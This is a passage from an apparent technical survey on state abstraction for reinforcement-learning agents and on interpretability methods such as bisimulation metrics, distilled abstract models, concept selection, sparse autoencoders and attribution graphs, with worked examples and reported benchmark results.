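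Better proofs could improve some of these limits, but only so far. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study tasks that last a fixed number of steps H. Let ηR be the largest difference in reward between merged states, and ηP the largest difference in their transition probabilities, summed over destination groups. The loss in one episode is then at most of the order of

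H × ηR + ½ × H² × ηP

If both differences are 0.01, the limit is 0.6 out of 10 for a 10-step task and 51 out of 100 for a 100-step task. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the limit is tight up to a constant factor, so in the worst case, small errors in a model's transitions build up this fast over a long task.

### Bisimulation and distances between states

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives a standard definition of bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Some versions also require the states to have the same labels, such as "unsafe". The definition refers to itself, but one can find the groups by starting with large ones and splitting them until the states within each group meet these conditions.

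In the corridor with two switches, all four switch settings start in one group and the exit in another. Walking has a reward of −1 in every setting, but it reaches the exit with probability 1 in the two lit settings and 0.5 in the two dark ones, so the group splits into lit and dark. From either dark setting, the agent reaches the exit with probability 0.5 and stays in the dark group with probability 0.5, so no further split is needed. Bisimulation therefore separates lit settings from dark ones, which Topin and Veloso's scores did not do.

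Bisimulation also makes predictions over several steps exact, because for a given choice of actions, the next group depends only on the current group. This property is called lumpability. The single-node graph of the corridor lacked it, so its predictions got worse with each step.

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes bisimulation as one of the strictest forms of state abstraction. Bisimulation separates two states if any action would have different consequences in them, even an action the agent never takes. To describe a single policy, one can compare states under that policy alone. But even then, changing a probability from 0.5 to 0.501 in one of two otherwise equivalent dark settings would separate them.

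A bisimulation distance measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. For a fixed policy π, the version based on rewards satisfies

d(s₁, s₂) = (1 − γ) × |Rπ(s₁) − Rπ(s₂)| + γ × W(Pπ(s₁), Pπ(s₂))

Rπ(s) is the expected reward in state s and Pπ(s) is the probability distribution over the next state. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability between two states counts as the amount moved times the distance d between them. The distance d is 0 exactly when the two states are bisimilar in their rewards.

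Take the corridor with γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent earns 0 after it leaves. A dark state differs from the exit in its reward, and half of its probability stays in the dark:

d(dark, exit) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × d(dark, exit), which gives 0.182

d(dark, lit) = 0.9 × 0.5 × d(dark, exit) = 0.082

The values of two states differ by at most d/(1 − γ). Here that limit is 0.82, which is exactly the difference between the value in the light (−1) and the value in the dark (−1.82).

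These distances also give guarantees for approximate groups. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a limit of 2σ/(1 − γ) on the error in optimal values when every state is within σ of its group's representative. It notes that this limit, too, is loose when γ is large. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the distances and their guarantees to undiscounted total and average rewards, where dividing by 1 − γ is impossible.

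*A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) proves that one such abstraction is optimal for "faithfulness", meaning that it discards the least information about behaviour among abstractions with the same limit on lost value. The proof covers faithfulness to a decision process, but not to a network trained to act in that process.

### Learning a small model of an unknown environment

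Many control tasks have infinitely many states and unknown transition probabilities, so nobody can compute their bisimulation distances directly. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) instead learns a small model from a trained agent's behaviour. The paper's VAE-MDP uses an encoder φ to turn each state into a short string of bits, the abstract state. It also has a table-like model of rewards and transitions between abstract states, and a distilled policy that imitates the original network but takes only the abstract state as input. Software for checking finite models can then calculate, for example, how likely the distilled policy is to reach an unsafe state.

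Two losses measure how well the small model fits the environment:

L_R = average of |actual reward − model's reward|

L_P = average of W(actual distribution of the next abstract state, model's distribution)

The averages cover the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment. Because the abstract states are discrete, W is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of abstract states.

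Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, state the two resulting guarantees in a simple form. If ξ(s) is the long-run share of time the distilled policy spends in state s, then

average of d(s, φ(s)) ≤ (L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ)

d(s₁, s₂) ≤ (L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)), if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂)

The first inequality implies that if the losses are small, the real states behave much like their abstract versions on average. The second limits the distance between two individual states that share an abstract state, but it is much weaker for rare states. If the agent spends a thousandth of its time in each of the two states, the limit on their distance is 2,000 times the limit on the average. If the states form a continuum, any exact state usually has probability 0, so the second inequality, taken literally, gives no limit.

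The reward loss is easy to estimate by running the distilled policy and averaging the errors. The transition loss is harder, because measuring the actual distribution would mean returning to the same state many times. Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper limit on it instead, by averaging

1 − (the model's probability for the abstract state that came next)

The agent needs at most about ln(4/δ)/(2e²) steps to get both estimates within an error e with probability at least 1 − δ. For the values used in the experiments, e = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this bound is about 33,400 steps, however large the environment is.

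This estimate penalises randomness as well as mistakes. A perfect model of the dark corridor assigns probability 0.5 each to leaving and staying. Whichever happens, the estimate for that step is 0.5, although the true transition loss is 0.

The guarantees rest on three assumptions. The agent must eventually settle into the same pattern of visits to states wherever it starts, which is true of tasks that restart after each episode. Rewards must be scaled between −½ and ½. The encoder must preserve every label, so it can't merge a state labelled "unsafe" with one that isn't. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by copying the labels into reserved bits of the abstract state. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which distinctions to label.

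They tested VAE-MDPs on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, and the reward loss stayed low, but the transition loss mostly ended between 0.2 and 0.6. Training was delicate because the encoder tended to map everything to one or two abstract states. This collapse can even improve the transition loss, because a model with only one abstract state always predicts the next one correctly.

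The 2023 version, the WAE-MDP, includes the two losses directly in its training objective, whereas the VAE-MDP minimises substitutes for them. The WAE-MDP also models the bits of the next abstract state jointly. In one example, a model that treated three bits as independent put 37.5% of its probability on combinations that matched none of the four abstract states, including some labelled both "goal" and "unsafe". The WAE-MDP distilled policies up to ten times faster, and its models were generally more accurate. The table gives the results at γ = 0.99, with the limit that the first inequality gives for these losses in the fifth column.

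| Task | Abstract states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Limit on average distance | Measured difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 40 | 3.71 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 39 | 2.84 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 68 | 2.22 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 15 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 56 | 4.33 |

With rewards scaled as the theorem assumes, the distance can never exceed 1, so all five limits hold trivially. At γ = 0.99, the two losses would have to total less than about 0.01 for the inequality to give a limit below 1. The 2021 paper gives a separate limit, without the reward loss, for properties based on labels, such as the probability of failure. For these models, that limit ranges from 13 to 64, although a probability can't exceed 1. The true transition losses may be lower than the estimates,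 but they would have to be at least 13 times lower to bring even the smallest of these limits below 1.

The last column is better evidence. It compares the distilled policy's value at the start of the task in the real environment with its value in the small model. With rewards in a range of width 1, these values could differ by up to 100, so differences between 0.04 and 4.33 suggest that the models are fairly accurate from that starting point. Delgrange and colleagues also calculated discounted probabilities of failure in the small models, and none was higher than about 0.07. Those calculations are exact for the models, but applying them to the real environment relies on the measurements, because the inequalities are too loose to support it.

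### Choosing concepts for an agent

The abstract states in these models are strings of bits that need not mean anything to a person. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) applies the same theory to named concepts. In its agents, one network answers yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the paddle is above the centre. A policy then chooses an action from the answers alone, so it treats any two states with the same answers as the same state. The problem is to choose k concepts from a longer list of K so that the agent can still act well.

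Raman and colleagues define a concept set's abstraction error as the largest difference in any action's value between two states with the same answers. This is the ε of Abel and colleagues, so the same limit on lost value applies. They prove that finding the best set of concepts is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), uses action values from an already trained policy and minimises

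Σ D(s, s′) × (1 − Y(s, s′))

D(s, s′) is the largest difference in any action's value between the two states, and Y(s, s′) is 1 if the algorithm counts them as separated and 0 otherwise. It works under four constraints:

- It can choose at most k concepts.
- It can count two states as separated only if they differ in at least one chosen concept.
- If it counts one pair as separated, it must also separate every pair with a larger D.
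- It must separate at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the trained policy acts differently.

An example with four states arranged in a ring shows why the choice of concepts matters. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns 1 in states 1 and 3 and nothing elsewhere. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is equally likely to start anywhere. If its only concept is "The number is even", it can stay in the odd states and move out of the even ones, which earns 9.5 on average, the best possible result. If its only concept is "The number is a multiple of 3", it can't distinguish states 1, 2 and 4, so its best policy is to stay in state 3 and keep moving in one direction otherwise. This policy averages 9.1 because it leaves state 1 unnecessarily.

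This example also shows how loose the limit on lost value can be. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 but only 8.1 in state 2, so the second concept has an abstraction error of 1.9. The theorem therefore limits the loss to 2 × 1.9/0.01 = 380, but the actual loss is at most 0.9 from any starting state.

If each of the trained policy's estimated action values is off by at most δ, the concepts that DRS selects have an abstraction error at most 4δ above the smallest possible. The difference between two values can be wrong by up to 2δ, so the chosen set can look better than it is and the best set worse, each by up to 2δ. Even a small δ can greatly raise the limit on lost value. At γ = 0.9, a δ of 0.01 adds 8 to the limit, and with rewards between 0 and 1 an agent can earn at most 10.

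Errors in the concept answers are harder to protect against. Raman and colleagues prove that if an adversary can make each concept predictor wrong in even one state, it can force the largest possible abstraction error, whatever concepts are chosen. The adversary takes the two states whose action values differ most and, in one of them, flips the answer to every concept that distinguishes them, so the agent can't tell them apart. Even 99.9% accuracy therefore doesn't rule out the worst case.

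Random, independent errors are easier to handle. If a predictor is right 95% of the time, two states that differ in the concept it predicts still get different predictions with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.905. A second version of the algorithm, DRS-log, accounts for these probabilities.

Raman and colleagues tested the algorithms on CartPole, three games and a simulator of insulin dosing for diabetes, choosing a quarter of the available concepts each time. With perfect concept answers, DRS earned more reward than random selection and two simple rules in four of the five tasks, but did poorly in Pong. Its advantage over the best alternative ranged from 5% in a boxing game to 159% in CartPole. With learned concept predictors, DRS and DRS-log did best or nearly so in all four tasks tested. In MiniGrid, where an agent must find a key and open a door, DRS consistently chose concepts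 about which way the agent was facing, while the two simple rules left these out.

However, the experiments tested a slightly different version of DRS from the one in the theorem. Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the smallest possible abstraction error when ρ is 0 and all the constraints hold. In the experiments, they set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the third constraint because enforcing it gave worse results in CartPole. Without that constraint, the algorithm minimises a total over all merged pairs, which can be small even if the two members of one pair are very different. The results are good evidence that DRS picks useful concepts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the tested version finds the smallest abstraction error.

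They also tested the agents while a person corrected half of their concept answers. Agents with concepts chosen by DRS did best after the corrections in all four tasks, with a margin of 87% in MiniGrid but only 0.5% in boxing. A theorem in the paper predicts that better concepts stay better at every level of correction. But it assumes that a smaller abstraction error always leads to at least as much reward when the answers are perfect, and that rankings don't change with accuracy, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

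### Lost reward and wrong predictions

None of these theorems limits how often an abstraction will be wrong about a network's actions. Suppose two actions have optimal values of 1.00 and 0.99 in one state, and 0.99 and 1.00 in another. At ε = 0.01, an abstraction may merge the two states, because neither action's value differs by more than 0.01 between them. An optimal network takes the first action in one state and the second in the other, so a summary that names a single action for both states must be wrong about one of them. If a task consisted entirely of such pairs, with all states visited equally often, the summary would get half of the network's actions wrong, even though each action it named would be worth at most 0.01 less than the network's.

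Even with a tolerance of 0, a state abstraction can fail to preserve a network's behaviour. In the ring of four states, states 2 and 4 are bisimilar, and moving left or right is equally good in both. A network might always move towards state 1, going left from state 2 and right from state 4. Merging states 2 and 4 into "even" loses no reward, but no rule that gives one action for "even" can reproduce what the network does.

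The first step of the proof by Abel and colleagues shows that the small model's estimate of each action's value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). The model therefore ranks the best action first whenever that action beats the others by more than 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, the required margin is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99. Many decisions in a long task probably have smaller margins, since an agent can often correct a poor move on the next step.

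Even this guarantee concerns the optimal action, and a trained network may not act optimally. Optimal action values are properties of the task, and one can compute them without examining the network. An abstraction based on them could therefore be an excellent guide to driving the taxi and still miss a consistent error in the network's driving, such as turning the wrong way at one corner.

To predict the network's behaviour, one can add the condition that two states are merged only if the network takes the same action in both. *ATA* forms clusters that meet this condition. If the groups also satisfy bisimulation under the network's own policy, the summary exactly predicts the next action and the probability of each next group. For a real network, though, such a summary might need almost as many groups as there are states.

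The guarantees for VAE-MDPs and WAE-MDPs have a different limitation: they apply to the distilled policy, not to the network it imitates. Delgrange and colleagues compare the two policies by the reward they earn, which doesn't show that they act alike. The distilled policy acts the same way in all states that share an abstract state, while the original network might not. Delgrange and colleagues count this as an advantage because it can remove fragile behaviour. But wherever distillation changes the behaviour in this way, the distilled policy is wrong as an explanation of the original network.

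This gap closes if the distilled policy replaces the network, because the small model then describes the policy in use. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) does this by training distilled policies for separate rooms, with guarantees on their value, and combining them with a planner. *Deep SPI* (2025) uses reward and transition losses during training to guarantee that updates improve the agent's policy. On Atari games, it was competitive with PPO, a standard training method, and often did better.

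Replacing the network creates a separate risk, because the agent then gathers data only from states its abstraction leads it to. Kandemir and Çelikok study agents that choose an abstraction by how well it predicts its own abstract states. They prove that an abstraction can merge states with different best actions and still predict its own states well, while the data the agent collects contains no evidence against it. The losses of Delgrange and colleagues are similarly limited because they are averaged over the states that the distilled policy visits, so low losses are no evidence of how well the model would do in other states.

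## Features found inside the network

Raman and colleagues' agents act on a fixed list of named concepts, a state abstraction that lets anyone see the concepts behind a decision. Ordinary networks have no such list. A layer may have thousands of activations, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers use two main methods to find features in these activations. Concept methods find a direction in activation space for each concept and estimate its effect on the output. Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of many thousands of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input.

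### Directions for concepts

Researchers can use labelled examples to find a direction for a concept they have already named. To find "striped", a researcher runs the network on pictures with and without stripes, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The classifier's weights give the direction. The slope of an output along that direction estimates the concept's effect on the output. If the slope for "zebra" is positive, pushing the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

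In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja note that labelled images are expensive and that a fixed list of concepts may leave out something the network uses. They study methods that discover concepts instead. Most of these methods break down activations from many images into a few recurring components and treat each component as a concept. A person can guess what a component means from the images in which it is strongest. The methods also assign each concept an importance for each output, using gradients, Shapley values or similar calculations.

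Each of these methods came with its own test of faithfulness. Many of the tests removed concepts and measured the change in output, which has the same problems as removing pixels. Others rebuilt the activations from the concepts and ran the rest of the network on the result. These reconstruction tests don't use the concepts' importance scores, so they can't detect wrong ones.

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), calculates the network's outputs from the explanation alone, using arithmetic simple enough for a reader to follow. They apply it to the last layer, where the score of class i is a weighted sum of the activations h. The list of weights fᵢ has a length αᵢ and a direction vᵢ, so, leaving out a constant,

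yᵢ = h · fᵢ = αᵢ × (h · vᵢ)

With weights (3, 4), for example, the length is 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (2, 1) extend 2 units along that direction, so the score is 10. The last layer therefore already has the form of a concept explanation, with one direction per class and an importance equal to its length. SURF puts the explanation's own concepts in their place:

ŷᵢ = Σ αᵢₖ × cᵢₖ

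where cᵢₖ is the amount of concept k that the method finds in the activations and αᵢₖ is its importance for class i. Suppose a method returns the single direction (1, 0) with importance 5. At (2, 1) it gives the correct score of 10, but at (1, 2) it gives 5 and the network gives 11.

SURF reports two errors. The first is the average absolute difference between yᵢ and ŷᵢ over all classes. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences after converting both sets of scores to probabilities. This is the share of probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes.

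Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on three explanations whose relative quality they knew. The best was the last layer itself, the next kept its directions but had random importances, and the worst was entirely random. SURF gave probability errors of 0, 0.862 and 0.883, respectively. An older measure, which trains a small network to rebuild the activations, matched the original network's top class on 9% of images with the best explanation and on 98% with the entirely random one. Another measure gave a perfect result even when the importances were random. SURF's zero error for the best explanation is guaranteed because its formula copies the last layer, and its errors for the other two barely differ. But of the three measures, only SURF ranked the explanations correctly.

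They then tested seven methods on a network that sorts photographs into about a hundred kinds of object, with five concepts per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| C-SHAP | Directions trained to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | Repeated matrix factorisation | 0.878 | 90.6% |
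| ICE | Matrix factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | Subspaces instead of single directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | MCD with automatic image segmentation | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of these methods is faithful. On a second task, judging faces for attributes, only three of the six methods they could run did much better than chance. On a third, estimating a person's age, the ages predicted from the sparse autoencoder's explanations differed from the network's estimates by 3.7 years on average, and those from CDISCO's by 32.6. Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to methods that learn a class's concepts only from pictures of that class, because concepts learned from bicycles, for example, must also give a sensible bicycle score for a picture of a cat. Using more concepts often did not make the explanations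 more faithful.

The verdict depends on taking the importances literally, as amounts to multiply by. CRAFT gets them from a sensitivity analysis, which does not guarantee that they are the right size for this. An explanation can therefore give the right class nine times out of ten and still get the probabilities badly wrong. This may not matter to a user who only wants to know which concepts favoured the winning class, but it will mislead anyone who reads the importances as amounts. SURF also covers only the last layer, where a perfect explanation is already available, though not in terms of named concepts. Its formula does not apply to earlier layers, where the relationship between concepts and outputs is not linear.

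### How a sparse autoencoder works

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the idea behind these tools, known as the superposition hypothesis. A network may represent far more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature activities z, most of them 0, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

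z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ zⱼ

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on the total activity, with its strength set by λ. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the average loss small. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction.

Suppose a layer has two activations, x = (3.3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 1 and no constants, three ways of describing x compare as follows.

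| Activity of A, B and C | Reconstruction | Squared error | Total activity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0.09 | 5 | 5.09 |
| 0.3, 0, 5 | (3.3, 4) | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 3.3, 4, 0 | (3.3, 4) | 0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The first description has the lowest loss of the three, although it leaves out part of the activation. Lowering the activity of C from 5 to 4.68 reduces the loss further, to 4.99, but raises the squared error to 0.31. The penalty therefore pushes feature activities below the values that would reconstruct the activation more accurately. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest activities, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU sets any activity below a learned threshold to 0.

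The last two rows both reconstruct x perfectly with two active features, but they use different features. Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, argues that this is a general problem. Even with no error and a fixed number of active features, the dictionary is not unique, so it is unclear which features are the true ones. In practice, the pressure towards sparsity also always causes some error.

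An explanation built from these features can involve four different claims:

- The features reconstruct the activations.
- The network's output stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the activations.
- Each feature is active on the inputs that its label describes.
- Changing a feature changes the output in the way its label suggests.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. If the following layer computes ReLU(x₁ − 3), the original activations in the example give 0.3, but the reconstruction (3, 4) gives 0. Even a small reconstruction error can therefore remove information that the next layer's output depends on.

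### Reconstruction and substitution

Researchers usually measure reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a high value means the autoencoder has found the right features. They made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers produced by mixing about 20 of 3,200 known directions. Some directions were far more common than others, as seems true of real networks. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. One of them, TopK, found 43% of the true directions, while the other three found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

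Even when every direction was equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of 3,200, though it still explained about two-thirds of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but this success doesn't seem to carry over to language models, where TopK showed no similar advantage.

To test the second claim, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction and measure how much the network's next-word predictions change. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed random. Versions with completely random parts were only modestly worse at preserving the predictions. A version whose directions stayed close to random did about as well as a fully trained ReLU autoencoder, and sometimes better. Substitution measures how much information the dictionary loses, but it can't identify the right dictionary, since both exact descriptions in the example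 would leave the output unchanged.

### Random baselines

The same random versions also did well on tests of meaning. Korznikov and colleagues' headline comparison covers three of them:

- Labels: one language model describes a feature from passages in which it is strongly active, and another uses the description to predict which new passages activate it. The scores were 0.87 with random parts and 0.90 with full training.
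- Sparse probing: a classifier has to recognise something such as a person's profession from a single feature. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72.
- Causal editing: features from "Tokyo" replace those for "Paris", in a form of interchange intervention. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

The three random scores do not all come from the same autoencoder, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that training hardly matters. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, with about 160 of 73,728 features active at a time.

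| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 comes from the version with fixed directions, and the 0.73 from the version whose directions could move. No random version matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The 0.55 is therefore barely better than doing nothing, and learned directions do matter for editing.

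The directions in the version that scored 0.73 could also move further from their random starting points than "near random" implies. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a direction can meet this minimum and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature it needs to represent. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, the editing score was still 0.68, and the freedom to move explains that result less well.

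Across models, layers and designs, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training therefore usually helps, but on some tests it helps so little that a good score is poor evidence of training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

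Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. Features from models with random weights were about as interpretable as features from trained models. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so "active on the word 'river'" can be an accurate label, even though it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned to do with it.

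### An audit of the benchmarks

Most comparisons of sparse autoencoders rely on a collection of tests called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of these tests by repeating each with different random seeds, following scores during training, and using artificial data with known features.

Two tests, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, did badly, and Chanin recommends using neither. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It removes the features most associated with the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias goes away. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features that matter most to one classifier and checks that related classifiers still work. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell as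 training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse. On artificial data, Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones at its standard setting. With 500 features removed, its scores had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality.

The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual 5. It gave nearly the same score every time and distinguished very different autoencoders, but it was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design. Chanin compared four such variants and could confidently distinguish their differences from chance on only 7 of 34 measures, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several tests, a different variant scored best in each of three training runs.

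The near-tie between 0.69 and 0.72 in the comparison with random baselines may also be partly because the five-dataset probing test is too noisy to detect a difference. Chanin estimates that two single runs of the test have to differ by 0.035 before the difference means anything, which is slightly more than the gap here. That threshold does not transfer exactly, because the estimate comes from a different autoencoder on the same layer, and Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs.

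The audit could not check the label test or the causal editing test against known features, because both tests need real language. Their good repeatability therefore shows only that they measure something consistently.

### Activity and effect

A feature may be active exactly when its label says and still do something else to the output. The usual test is steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activations while the model writes:

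x′ = x + α × m × v

Here m is a typical strength for the feature, such as its maximum activity, and α is a chosen factor. If the label is "cake", the model should start writing about cake.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and compared their label scores with their steering scores. For the steering scores, a language model rated how well the steered text included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the autoencoder with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The association was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared for those with hundreds of active features.

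Selecting the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next word raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. The correlation between steering scores and label scores then fell to about 0, so label scores are a poor guide to which autoencoder to use for steering. Because the comparison is between whole autoencoders, it doesn't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same autoencoder.

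*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examines why the effects of removing a feature are hard to predict. Removing a feature always moves the activations along the same direction, but later layers combine that change with the rest of the prompt. The paper's method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes one feature in up to 64 contexts and records how the score of every possible next word changes. It then compares the directions of these changes using their average cosine similarity, which is 1 if they all point the same way. If they don't, the method checks for other patterns, such as changes that all lie within a few dimensions.

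They applied it to two groups of features in Gemma-2-2B. The first group had been useful for editing which country a city belongs to. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 had a single consistent direction of effect. Depending on the autoencoder's design, between 14% and 36% had effects confined to a few dimensions. The second group was active in tasks such as finding an earlier sequence of random words and copying the word that came next. Of the 239 features in this group, 3 had a single consistent direction of effect.

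The second group did affect the output. In one task, removing nine of the features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similar features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average. A feature can therefore be important without pushing the output in a fixed direction. This is expected of a copying feature, because the right word changes with the prompt. The label "helps to copy the next word" may be correct even though nobody could use the feature to make the model say "apple". The results are a bigger problem for labels that name a fact or a topic, because a reader would expect those features to have similar effects everywhere. The results come from one layer of one small model, and many features fitted none of the patterns the method looks for.

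### What defenders reply

*AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, is the best-known negative result. On its tests, steering with sparse autoencoders worked less well than simple alternatives, and asking the model to mention the topic worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the features had poor labels. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. If a feature is active throughout posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere, it gets the label "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, steering then did about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. It still did not do as well as prompting.

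Jørgensen and Hansen's selection process included a check on whether a feature influenced the output at all. Leaving out that check made only a modest difference, so features chosen just for matching a topic also tended to cause text about it. This supports the fourth claim for a small, carefully chosen set of features labelled with common topics. It is much weaker evidence about an ordinary feature picked at random from the dictionary, which is what someone reading a finished explanation will often meet. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it for research more than for products.

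A different defence of sparse autoencoders is that critics have tested them on the wrong task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that they may be worse than alternatives when people already know which concept they want. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features under difficult conditions such as scarce data, and Chanin reports that ordinary classifiers did better. But an ordinary classifier needs labelled examples of the concept, whereas an autoencoder can reveal a concept nobody had thought of, such as an unexpected bias in a model's decisions.

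A dictionary with many wrong features can still be useful, because its suggestions only have to be worth checking. Potts doubts how unconstrained the search is, because the dictionary has a fixed size and a concept's absence from it does not show that the model lacks the concept. The search is also expensive. Potts estimates that training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders, would cost over $200,000 in computing time.

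### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network by learning to reproduce them, but it does not show how the network computes the activations that follow. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed using transcoders to describe the part of this computation done by multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In a language model, these blocks process each word's activations separately and alternate with attention layers, which move information between words. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output, using a wide layer in which few features are active.

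Anthropic's attribution graphs build on this. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with this transcoder produces a "replacement model" made of features that people can try to label. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of the work, also titled *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model with the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token (a word or part of one) as the original model on 50% of prompts.

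The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it can't explain every prompt, and the graphs use a corrected version instead. According to Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, this "local" replacement model adds back the transcoder's error at each layer for the prompt being studied. It also fixes the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. With the attention patterns fixed, the features influence one another linearly, so the contributions to each feature can be added up.

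The graph has a node for each active feature, input token and likely output, and an "error node" for each correction. The arrows show direct effects. If one feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to a second feature, it contributes 3 to the second feature's input. If an error node contributes another 1 and nothing else contributes, the total is 4, and a quarter of it is unexplained.

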